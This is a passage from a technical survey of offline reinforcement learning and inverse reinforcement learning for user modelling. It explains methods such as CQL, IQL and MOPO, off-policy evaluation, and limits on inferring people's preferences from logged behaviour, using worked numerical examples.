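Offline reinforcement learning has three uses in user modelling. A researcher who has inferred a reward by IRL can use offline reinforcement learning to optimise a policy for that reward, as Zeng and colleagues did with their simulated robots. A developer can use it to learn how people respond to a system's actions, since the action value of sending a reminder depends on what users tend to do after getting one. A developer can also build a user simulator from the log and train the system in it.

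A policy meant to predict viewers does so badly if it earns more of the inferred reward than the viewers in the log did. Most offline methods also steer the policy away from actions that are rare in the log, so a simulated viewer may never take such an action because of the algorithm, not because any real viewer dislikes it.

### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose an app can send reminders under scheme A or scheme B, and the reward is 1 if the user then opens the app and 0 if not. The log contains 1,000 reminders sent under scheme A, with a mean reward of 0.10, and two sent under scheme B, with a mean reward of 1.0. An algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimated value will choose B on the evidence of two reminders.

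If B really works 10% of the time, the chance of two successes in two tries is only 1%. But real products have many rarely used options. Among 100 options like B, each tried twice, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and choosing the option with the highest observed success rate will then select one that does.

Repeated value updates then spread the error. Q-learning replaces each action value with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

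*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Suppose the app faces the same choice every day, the discount factor is 0.9, and both schemes really work 10% of the time. The true value of each action is then 0.10 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The estimate for B starts at zero and rises with each update to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually 10. The estimate for A rises to 0.10 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, because the app can use A today and B tomorrow. This is about nine times the true value, even though A has 1,000 records.

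Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It gets worse when the log has no record of an action, because a neural network still returns a value for it, based on whatever the network treats as similar. They list two further causes: a few records give a distorted picture of what usually happens next, and training concentrates on situations that are common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy will meet. An online system that overrates an action will try it, get a worse result than predicted, and correct its estimate. An offline system cannot make this correction because it cannot try the action.

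Their experiments used the simulated hopper robot and DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns action values and a policy together. In one test, two copies of DDPG learned simultaneously from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm received a million steps from a trained expert. It soon moved to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem in Atari games, where the algorithms of the time did worse than the policy that generated their data.

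### Staying near recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits the choice to actions resembling those in the log. It trains a generative model *G* to produce the kinds of action that the log contains for a given state, and then selects among its suggestions:

π(*s*) = the action with the highest *Q* among *n* draws from *G*(*s*), each adjusted by at most Φ

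This is behaviour cloning when there is one draw and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when draws and adjustments are unlimited. In the reminder example, scheme B makes up 0.2% of the records, so ten draws from an accurate generative model would include scheme B only about 2% of the time.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple, tabular version of BCQ learns a policy that does at least as well as the one that produced the log, starting from any recorded state. The proof assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, but people are less predictable than that. The tabular version also excludes only actions that never appear in the log, so it would still choose scheme B. In the robot tests, the full BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the logged behaviour in every task, though cloning still did best when the data came from an expert.

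A simpler method, TD3+BC, puts the same idea into one formula, which *Expert or not?* (2025) gives as choosing the policy that maximises

average over the log of λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²

The first term favours actions with high values, and the second, the imitation term, penalises distance from the recorded action *a*. The weight λ balances the two. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the recorded actions are poor, the imitation term stops the policy from fully using better actions that its value estimates point to. For example, an app that has always sent too many reminders would learn to send only slightly fewer.

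### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the values. Their method, CQL, chooses *Q* to minimise

α · average of [ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)] + ½ · average of (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − target)²

The second term is ordinary value learning, where the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first term lowers the values of all actions *b*, especially the highest, and raises the value of the recorded action *a*. Under the softmax choice rule, the expression in square brackets is the negative log-probability of the recorded action. CQL therefore adds some behaviour cloning to value learning, and α sets how much.

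If choosing a reminder scheme is treated as a single decision with no later consequences, even α = 0.01 changes the choice from B to A. Scheme A's value stays at about 0.10, while scheme B's falls from 1.0 to about −0.62. The penalty has a large effect on B because the data contain only two records of it. It would lower B's value just as much if B really did work every time.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy does not exceed its true value, and that the α needed shrinks as the log grows. The guarantee covers the policy's average value in each state, so estimates for individual actions that are common in the log may still be too high.

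*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that the penalty can make value estimates too pessimistic. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose. This is awkward for app developers, because a log gets its coverage from random choices.

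### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It fits a state value *V* by minimising

average over the log of *w* · (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))²

The weight *w* is τ when *Q* is above *V* and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, *V* is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, *V* approaches the value of the best recorded action. The method alternates between fitting *V* with these weights and fitting *Q*(*s*, *a*) to *r* + γ*V*(*s′*).

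In the reminder example, again treated as a single choice, τ = 0.9 gives a state value of 0.116 and τ = 0.99 gives 0.25. Both are well below the 1.0 that an ordinary maximum would return, because two records can move the estimate only slightly.

IQL learns a policy by imitating the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(*Q* − *V*)) so that actions better than the average for their state get more weight. With τ = 0.9 and β = 3, the probability of scheme B rises from 0.2% to about 3%. The app would try B a little more often, which is sensible after two successes.

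Kostrikov and colleagues fit *V* separately to distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. If the formula favoured high outcomes directly, a poor reminder would look good when it happened to reach someone already picking up their phone. Averaging over next states removes the effect of such luck when an action has many records, but not when it has only two.

IQL can still do better than any trajectory in the log by joining parts of different ones, which researchers call stitching. One learner may have had a good first half of a course and a bad second half, while another had the reverse. If both passed through the same state in the middle, value updates can connect the two good halves. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods that improve on the logged policy only once did very poorly on maze tasks that require stitching, while IQL did well.

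The method rules out actions the old system never tried, and its performance depends on its settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high cut the total return by 16.2%, and leaving out a rescaling of the rewards cut it by 17.2%. A researcher with a simulated robot can discover such losses by running the policy, but a team with only a log can't run this check.

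### Pessimism in a learned world model

The remaining approach builds a simulator from the log and distrusts it where data are scarce. *MOPO* (2020) is the standard example. Like Offline ML-IRL, it trains a set of neural networks as a world model and lowers the reward wherever they are uncertain:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *u* measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets its weight. Because the policy is trained in the model, it can go somewhat beyond the recorded actions where the model's predictions are reliable. The paper proves that the resulting policy performs about as well as the best policy that stays where uncertainty is low.

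The proof requires *u* to be at least as large as the model's true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that in practice researchers estimate *u* with rules of thumb based on the set of networks. Networks trained on the same log can all make the same mistake, for instance if every recorded user was a volunteer, and their agreement can then be mistaken for certainty.

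Results have varied. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied a version of the method to physical robots. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

### When it beats cloning

Cloning needs no reward and has no extrapolated values to go wrong, so offline reinforcement learning has to justify its extra complexity. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared worst-case bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy. Their analysis assumes that the total reward of a trajectory is at most 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds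 are

cloning: (*C* − 1)*H*/2 + *SH*/*N*

offline reinforcement learning: √(*CSH*/*N*) + *CSH*/*N*

*S* is the number of states, *N* the number of records, and *H* = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task. *C* measures how well the log covers the best policy's behaviour and equals 1 when the best policy produced the log.

With 100 states, a million records and a length of 20, the bound for cloning is 0.002 if *C* is 1, and the bound for offline reinforcement learning is about 0.047, so cloning has the better guarantee. If *C* is 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.102, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning hardly changes. More data would not help cloning here, because a cloned policy copies the demonstrators' mistakes however many examples it has, and the first term of its bound therefore does not depend on *N*.

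Kumar and colleagues identify three situations that favour offline reinforcement learning over cloning. The first is when the log is noisy but includes the good actions. The shortfall of offline reinforcement learning then grows with the square root of the task's length, while that of cloning grows linearly. The second is when the policy starts from different situations than the demonstrators did. The third is when only a few moments in a task are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must grip it correctly, and the algorithm can use the rewards to identify which deviations are harmless.

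They tested this with CQL on simulated robots, giving both methods the same expert data. The figures are success rates or normalised scores, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | Script | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
| Close, open and grasp | Script | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | Script | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% |
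| Hammer | Human | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door | Human | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen | Human | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Relocate | Human | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Untuned CQL was usually worse than cloning. After tuning with only the logged data, it was clearly better on the scripted tasks. This advantage mostly disappears on the four tasks with human demonstrators, which are closer to user modelling. Tuned CQL led on one of these by less than the margin of error, trailed on another, and was level on two. The cloning scores were also biased upward because they came from the best version found during training.

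Noisy data made a much bigger difference. When Kumar and colleagues gave CQL imperfect demonstrations of the scripted tasks, including failed attempts, it succeeded 86% to 92% of the time. Cloning succeeded 15% to 33% of the time with the same amount of expert data. CQL could learn what to avoid from the failures because a reward marked which attempts had failed. App logs contain many failures too, but often have no signal of failure as clear as a dropped object.

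Cloning has since improved. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning with more expressive networks, such as diffusion models, performs about as well as many established offline methods. These networks can represent several ways of acting in the same state, which suits logs that mix many people's habits. However, the offline methods in that comparison date from 2019 to 2022. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* argues that offline reinforcement learning suits large logs of uneven quality better than it suits curated demonstrations. By that criterion, it suits a recommender's log well.

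### A recommender trained against a model of its users

Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, built IRecGAN, a shopping recommender that trains on simulated users. Its user model is a cloned policy that uses a recurrent neural network to condense a shopper's past clicks into a state. The model scores each recommended item against that state and turns the scores into click probabilities with a softmax. It also predicts whether the shopper will buy the clicked item.

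Three assumptions simplify the model: the shopper clicks exactly one item on every list, unclicked items have no effect on later behaviour, and rewards depend only on clicked items. The model therefore cannot represent someone who sees ten poor suggestions and gives up without clicking.

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Fit the user model to the log by making the recorded clicks and purchases as probable as possible.
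2. Let the recommender and the user model interact to generate artificial sessions.
3. Train a third network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a session is real.
4. Score each unfinished artificial session by completing it several times and averaging the discriminator's estimates. Call this score *q*.
5. Update the user model so that artificial clicks with high scores become more probable, while continuing to fit the recorded clicks, which have a score of 1.
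6. Update the recommender to earn *q*(1 + 3*r*) at each step, where *r* is the purchase reward, using both real and artificial sessions.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat. The score *q* corrects for bias because a perfect discriminator would return

probability in the log / (probability in the log + probability in the simulation)

If the simulation produces a session nine times as often as it occurs in the log, the session's score is 0.1, and a purchase in it counts for a tenth as much. The recommender therefore gains little from exploiting simulated shoppers who buy things that real shoppers do not.

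This is another form of pessimism, and it has a similar drawback. The log reflects the old recommender's choices as well as the shoppers' behaviour, so a session can look artificial either because no shopper would behave that way or because the old recommender never offered those items. The discriminator cannot distinguish these two cases, so a real improvement in the recommendations may lower the score.

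Bai and colleagues first tested the system in an artificial shop with 10 states and 50 items, where they knew every item's true appeal. They varied the logs from 200 to 10,000 sessions and generated them with three different policies. IRecGAN earned the highest average reward in every reported setting except the log of 10,000 sessions with random recommendations. There the adversarially trained user model did better when used alone to rank items, because that much random data gave this simpler model enough examples of everything.

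They then used real shopping sessions from a 2016 competition, with about 65,000 for training and 1,720 for testing. Each system reordered the lists that shoppers had seen, and a clicked item counted as a correct answer.

| System | Precision in the top 10 | Precision at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Click model fitted to the log | 32.89% | 8.20% |
| Click model with adversarial training | 33.42% | 8.55% |
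| Recommender trained on simulated users, no discriminator | 34.12% | 6.44% |
| IRecGAN | 35.06% | 6.79% |

IRecGAN scored highest over the top ten items, but both click models were better at predicting the single most likely click. IRecGAN differs from the model in the third row only in its discriminator, which added about one percentage point over the top ten. None of these numbers measures purchases or satisfaction under the new recommendations, because the shoppers had responded only to the old ones.

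Later work has tried to learn the reward as well. Liu, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from action values, much as IQ-Learn does, and learn the recommender's policy at the same time. A penalty keeps successive versions of the policy close together. They tested the method on held-out data from two shopping sites. On one site, its top five items included the one the shopper clicked 33.1% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing reinforcement learning method and 21.1% for cloning.

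The reward that Liu and colleagues infer is high for recommendations typical of the log and low for those typical of the new policy, so it partly describes what the old recommender tended to recommend. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) reports that many newer systems use conservative value estimates, as CQL does, but still identifies the mismatch between the log and the learned policy as the basic difficulty.

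### Estimating a policy's value from the log

Before releasing a new recommender, a developer would like to know how well it will do. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from a log that another policy produced. The classic technique, importance sampling, gives each recorded action a weight:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.05 and the new one always chooses it, the weight is 20, because each record of that action also stands in for 19 occasions on which the old policy did something else. The weight of a whole trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. The estimate is the average, over all trajectories in the log, of each trajectory's weight times its total reward. It is correct on average if the log contains the old policy's probabilities and the old policy sometimes took every action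 the new one would take.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off when the weights are large. Five steps with a weight of 20 each give a session a total weight of 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Only one session in 3.2 million would match the new policy at every step, so a log of a million sessions has a 73% chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate zero. If one session matches and has a reward of 1, the estimate is 3.2, although no session can earn more than 1.

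*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the variance of importance-weighted estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. Weighting each reward only by the steps up to and including its own helps somewhat, but the last rewards are still multiplied by the product of the weights from all steps. Bai and colleagues met the same difficulty in training. A version of their recommender that used importance weights without simulated users had a top-ten precision of 28.13%, the lowest of all the systems they tested.

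The 2018 paper weights individual situations by how much more often the new policy would reach them, which avoids multiplying along the whole trajectory. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a method can reduce the mean squared error to the order of *H*²/*n*, for *n* trajectories of *H* steps, and that no method can do better. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. It also assumes the Markov property, so the guarantee would not apply if the state omitted a viewer's growing boredom.

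Fitted Q-evaluation instead learns the new policy's action values from the log, which avoids huge weights but brings back extrapolation error. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compares both techniques' estimates with true returns in a lunar-landing game.

| Policy | True return | Importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation |
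|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −153.64 | 53.39 | 9,225.93 |
| Trained online, average | −113.20 | 59.43 | 9,236.98 |
| Trained online, best | 139.05 | 62.96 | 9,244.85 |
| Trained offline, worst | −211.01 | 59.48 | 9,229.34 |
| Trained offline, average | −9.48 | 65.07 | 9,241.31 |
| Trained offline, best | 119.40 | 67.64 | 9,247.28 |

Both techniques rank the first three policies correctly relative to each other, and do the same for the last three, but they make mistakes when comparing policies across the two groups. Both rate the worst offline policy above the random one, which actually did better, and the best offline policy above the best online one. Their estimates are also useless for predicting the return.

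Singh and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation to choose what information an automated assistant should receive in a flight-style multitasking simulator, then tested the resulting assistant with 19 people. It reduced tracking errors and sped up responses to alarms compared with a rule-based assistant, but fuel-management failures rose from 5.4% to 10.2%. The trial did not test the designs that the evaluation had rejected, so it cannot show whether the evaluation chose the best one.

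## What mathematics shows about recovering preferences from behaviour

More data would reduce some errors in an inferred reward but not others. A reward is identified if unlimited data of the recorded kind would determine it uniquely. Preferences usually are not identified in this sense, but mathematicians can work out how much remains undetermined and which extra assumptions would determine it.

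### What choice frequencies leave open

Under the softmax choice rule, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their values:

ln(π(*a* | *s*) / π(*b* | *s*)) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*)

A log can therefore determine the differences between action values in a state, but never their level. In the museum study, with 72 states and eight possible actions, an unrestricted reward function has 576 entries. The eight action probabilities in each state add up to one, so only seven are free, and perfect knowledge of the visitors' behaviour would supply 504 numbers, 72 too few to determine the reward function.

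The missing numbers correspond to a known family of changes to the reward. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state and set

*r′*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[*h*(*s′*)] − *h*(*s*)

This is reward shaping, with the same form as the shaping terms in adversarial IRL. It moves reward earlier or later in time, adjusting for discounting. Every action value in state *s* falls by the same amount, *h*(*s*), so the choice probabilities don't change.

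If *h* is the state value *V*, the new reward is *Q* − *V*, which is the logarithm of the policy. The classification-and-regression method starts from this logarithm. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward describes what someone wants.

This matters only if the app changes. Suppose its designers make each session end after one more clip. Watching now brings the reward for that clip and nothing afterwards, so the log-odds of watching equal the reward for watching minus the reward for leaving. All the models in this table exactly reproduce the 80% rate of watching in the old log.

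| Discount factor | Reward for watching | Reward for leaving | Forecast of watching in the new app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.06 | 0 | 48% |
| 0.9 | −0.16 | −1 | 70% |
| 0.9 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 2 | 13% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |

The first and last rows are the two models fitted earlier, both with a reward of 0 for leaving. In the first model, the viewer stayed largely for the chance to choose again, which the new app removes. In the last, the viewer stayed largely for the clip itself, which the app keeps. Shaping the first model's reward gives the middle rows, with *h* equal to 1, 1.61 and −2 while the session is open and 0 once it has ended. Other values of *h* would give any forecast between 0 and 100%.

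Rawat and Rust state the general rule that rewards that are equivalent in the recorded environment can imply different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. The new app changes these probabilities.

### Actions that never occur in the log

In the example, we assumed that we know where every action leads. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider logs that cover only some actions. They assume that the decision-maker always takes a best action, and they look for the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the recorded behaviour is optimal.

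Testing whether a reward belongs to the feasible set requires comparing the value of the recorded action with the values of the alternatives, which depend on where those alternatives lead. If an action never appears in the log, its consequences remain unknown even when the log is infinite, so the feasible set cannot be worked out.

Suppose a viewer always watches the comedy clips on offer and never taps a button marked "Explore". A reward of 1 for comedy, 3 for cookery and 0 for tapping would explain this behaviour if the button leads to more comedy, but not if it leads to cookery, because then the viewer should have tapped it.

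Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim for two sets of rewards that a log can determine. The inner set contains the rewards that fit wherever the unrecorded actions lead, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one place they could lead. The true feasible set lies between them. A reward that values cookery at 3 is only in the outer set, while one that values it at 0.5 is in both, because the viewer would have no reason to tap the button under either possibility.

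Their algorithm PIRLO also uses pessimism to account for sampling error. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them, though it needs more data than a simpler version without this guarantee. One use is to check a hand-written reward, which cannot explain the behaviour if it falls outside the outer set.

The inner set is never empty, because it always contains the reward that assigns 0 to every recorded action and −1 to every other action, wherever the other actions lead. Like the logarithm of the policy, this reward only restates what the person did. The sets also don't account for a viewer who never noticed the button or was wrong about what it did, because an optimal decision-maker makes no such mistakes.

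### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how people turn preferences into choices. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, a function that turns rewards into policies. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If we observe the policy π, we learn only that *p*(*R*) = π.

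For every policy π and every reward, some planner maps that reward to π. One such planner returns π for every reward. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

Scientists often face many explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then give three explanations that work for any policy:

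- The person has no preferences and follows π regardless.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Each of these three explanations needs a description of π plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than π, because applying its planner to its reward produces π. These three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

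Most people would find it sensible to explain forty clips watched after midnight by saying that the viewer enjoys cookery, hates being tired and, at eleven in the evening, underestimates how tired they will be. This explanation has to specify which parts of the behaviour come from preference and which from error, and the policy π does not contain that information. The explanation is therefore longer, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

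Simplicity doesn't settle the sign of the reward either. Given any planner and reward, one can negate the reward and have the planner negate it back before using it, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. The explanation that a viewer loves the clips and is good at finding them is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the viewer hates them and is disastrously bad at avoiding them.

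Part of the argument is informal. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false in some languages, such as one designed to give the sensible explanation a one-character name. They argue that it holds in any "reasonable" language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Still, a language that gave short descriptions to sensible accounts of human error would have human judgement built into it, which is consistent with their conclusion that such judgement has to come from something other than the behaviour.

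A planner and reward with both signs reversed produce the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment, so a team that only wants forecasts need not choose between them. For the same reason, observing the person in more environments cannot show which pair is correct. The choice matters when a system tries to give people what they want, because the two pairs imply opposite recommendations. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite earlier work by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever a system with no knowledge of the reward does, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

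People often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share "normative assumptions", which cannot be deduced from observation. One such assumption is that the viewer's regret the next morning is evidence of their preferences. This is plausible, but nothing in the viewing log justifies trusting the viewer's judgement in the morning over their judgement the night before.

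### A choice rule that is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a rule that seems roughly right and hope that the inferred reward will be roughly right too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out when this hope is justified. Let *f* be the rule the researcher assumes and *g* the rule the person follows, each turning a reward into a policy. The researcher observes *g*(*R*\*), where *R*\* is the true reward, and returns some reward *R* for which *f*(*R*) = *g*(*R*\*). The rule *f* is ε-robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

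1. Whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), the two rewards are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), they are also at most ε apart, so the method would work if the assumed rule were correct.
3. The assumed rule can produce every policy that the person's rule can produce.
4. The two rules differ.

Skalse and Abate define a distance between two rewards based on how the rewards rank policies. They remove everything that cannot affect the ranking, such as shaping and overall scale, and then measure how far apart the remainders are. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. Most pairs of unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5.

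For both common versions of softmax choice, the inferred reward is robust to an error in the assumed choice rule only if the person behaves exactly as that rule would predict for some reward within ε of the true one. The error must therefore look like a slight difference in taste, and there is no particular reason to expect people's mistakes to take that form.

Skalse and Abate then prove that no rule that varies smoothly with the reward is robust to every small deviation in behaviour. For example, a viewer who barely prefers watching might watch 50.1% of the time, and one who barely prefers leaving might watch 49.9% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a tiny departure from the assumed rule can make one viewer look like the other. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because a large shaping term can meet the minimum without affecting behaviour.

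Errors in the discount factor are worse. If the assumed factor is wrong by any amount, the guarantee fails for every ε below 0.5. One of their examples can be adapted to a viewer who can leave now or watch one more clip and then leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising the reward for watching by 0.9*x* and lowering the reward for leaving afterwards by *x* does not change the viewer's behaviour, because the two changes cancel. With a discount factor of 0.89, watching gains 0.01*x*, and a large enough *x* makes it the better choice whatever the viewer preferred before. A researcher who assumes the wrong factor cannot tell the original rewards from the changed ones.

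Mistaken transition probabilities have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate construct two rewards for moving around a grid that are equivalent when the floor is slippery, so that steps may slide diagonally. On a dry floor, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), an earlier paper, is more encouraging about some errors. It tests only whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method models behaviour by applying softmax to action values that assume the person will choose perfectly from then on. The reward inferred with this model has the right optimal policies if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. Misjudging the overall amount of randomness doesn't change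 the ranking of policies under this model or under maximum causal entropy. The model in which people always choose optimally isn't robust to any error. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. In the discounting example, reversing a preference worth 1 requires an *x* of more than 100, and a method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to return such a solution. In the watch-or-leave example, with leaving fixed at 0, using 0.89 instead of 0.9 only moves the inferred reward from −0.062 to −0.046 and the forecast for the new app from 48% to 49%. Below about 0.86, however, the reward becomes positive, and the model ranks watching a single clip above leaving. This change would hardly affect the forecast, but a system that used the reward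 to decide what was good for the viewer would reverse its advice.

Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the rewards under consideration could weaken their results, provided the true reward stays within the limits. Experiments with deliberately wrong models of people are needed to measure how much damage realistic mistakes do. But researchers' uncertainty about discounting is much larger than 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and people may not use a constant discount factor at all. For example, someone may care a lot whether a pleasure comes now or in an hour, but hardly at all whether it comes in ten days or eleven. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the problem extends to such people. Two rewards can produce identical behaviour under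 one pattern of discounting and different behaviour under another.

### A known payoff for one action

Economists usually handle identification with an anchor action, as GLADIUS does. In the museum example, knowing that action's reward in every state would supply exactly the 72 missing numbers. If the discount factor and transition probabilities are also known, this removes the freedom in *h*.

The fit to the old log cannot show whether it is right to anchor leaving the app at a reward of 0. The anchor seems safe, as it does for quitting in the study of serialised fiction, because someone who has left gets nothing more from the app. The anchored model forecasts 48% watching in the new app. If viewers take some satisfaction in stopping by choice, so that leaving has a reward of 0.5, the model that fits the old log forecasts 37%. If they instead dread what is waiting outside the app, so that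 leaving has a reward of −0.5, the forecast is 60%.

An anchor also doesn't determine the discount factor. The forecasts of 48% and 80% both came from models that set the value of leaving to 0. Rawat and Rust say that researchers often treat the discount factor as known in advance, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that researchers can infer it if they restrict the reward in certain ways. Those restrictions are also assumptions about preferences, and researchers have to justify them.

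The approach is most convincing when outside evidence supports the anchor, such as a bus company's accounts showing the cost of a new engine. There is no similar record of how much a person values putting down their phone.

### The same person in two environments

Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. Observing the same preferences at work in another environment can therefore rule out most of the rewards that fitted the first. In the watch-or-leave example, let *w* be the reward for watching and *l* the reward for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the old log gives

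*w* − 0.1*l* = −0.06

If some viewers use the new app, their log-odds of watching there equal *w* − *l*. This gives a second equation, so we can solve for the value of leaving instead of assuming it. If 48% watch, the log-odds are −0.06, and the only solution to both equations is *w* = −0.06 and *l* = 0. If 70% watch, the log-odds are 0.84, so *l* is −1 and *w* is −0.16, as in the second row of the table.

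Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing", which means roughly that only a constant shaping term is compatible with both. The environments can differ in transition probabilities or in the discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and for three environments and notes that behaviour can never determine the constant.

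A researcher who can choose the environments may not need many of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh give an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed. This assumes the researcher can observe the person's behaviour in any environment, whereas an app team can manage only a few variants.

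The variants also have to differ enough. If the second app ends every session after one clip, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of watching shifts the inferred reward for leaving by about 0.04. If it ends the session after only 5% of clips, the same error shifts the inferred reward by about 0.4. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation error makes this sensitivity important in practice. Many product tests change a button or a colour, and we would learn very little about *h* from them.

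The calculation also assumes that the discount factor is known. A discount factor of 0.5, with rewards of 1.22 for watching and 1.29 for leaving, also gives 80% in the old app and 48% in the new one. If leaving really is worth 0, however, a share of 48% in the new app would imply a discount factor of 0.9, and a share of 80% would imply 0. A small trial of the new app would then be enough to distinguish between the two models, which was not possible with the old log.

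The method also requires preferences to stay the same when the environment changes. A viewer who resents being cut off may enjoy the last clip less, and anyone applying the equations would treat this as information about the old app. The method works from a log alone only if the log already contains a suitable change, such as an earlier redesign or different rules for different groups of users. When it does, the method is very useful because it replaces an assumption about preferences with an observation.

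### Doing without a single reward

When the purpose is a forecast, as it often is, it may not matter which reward is correct. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) found important classes of forecast that are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

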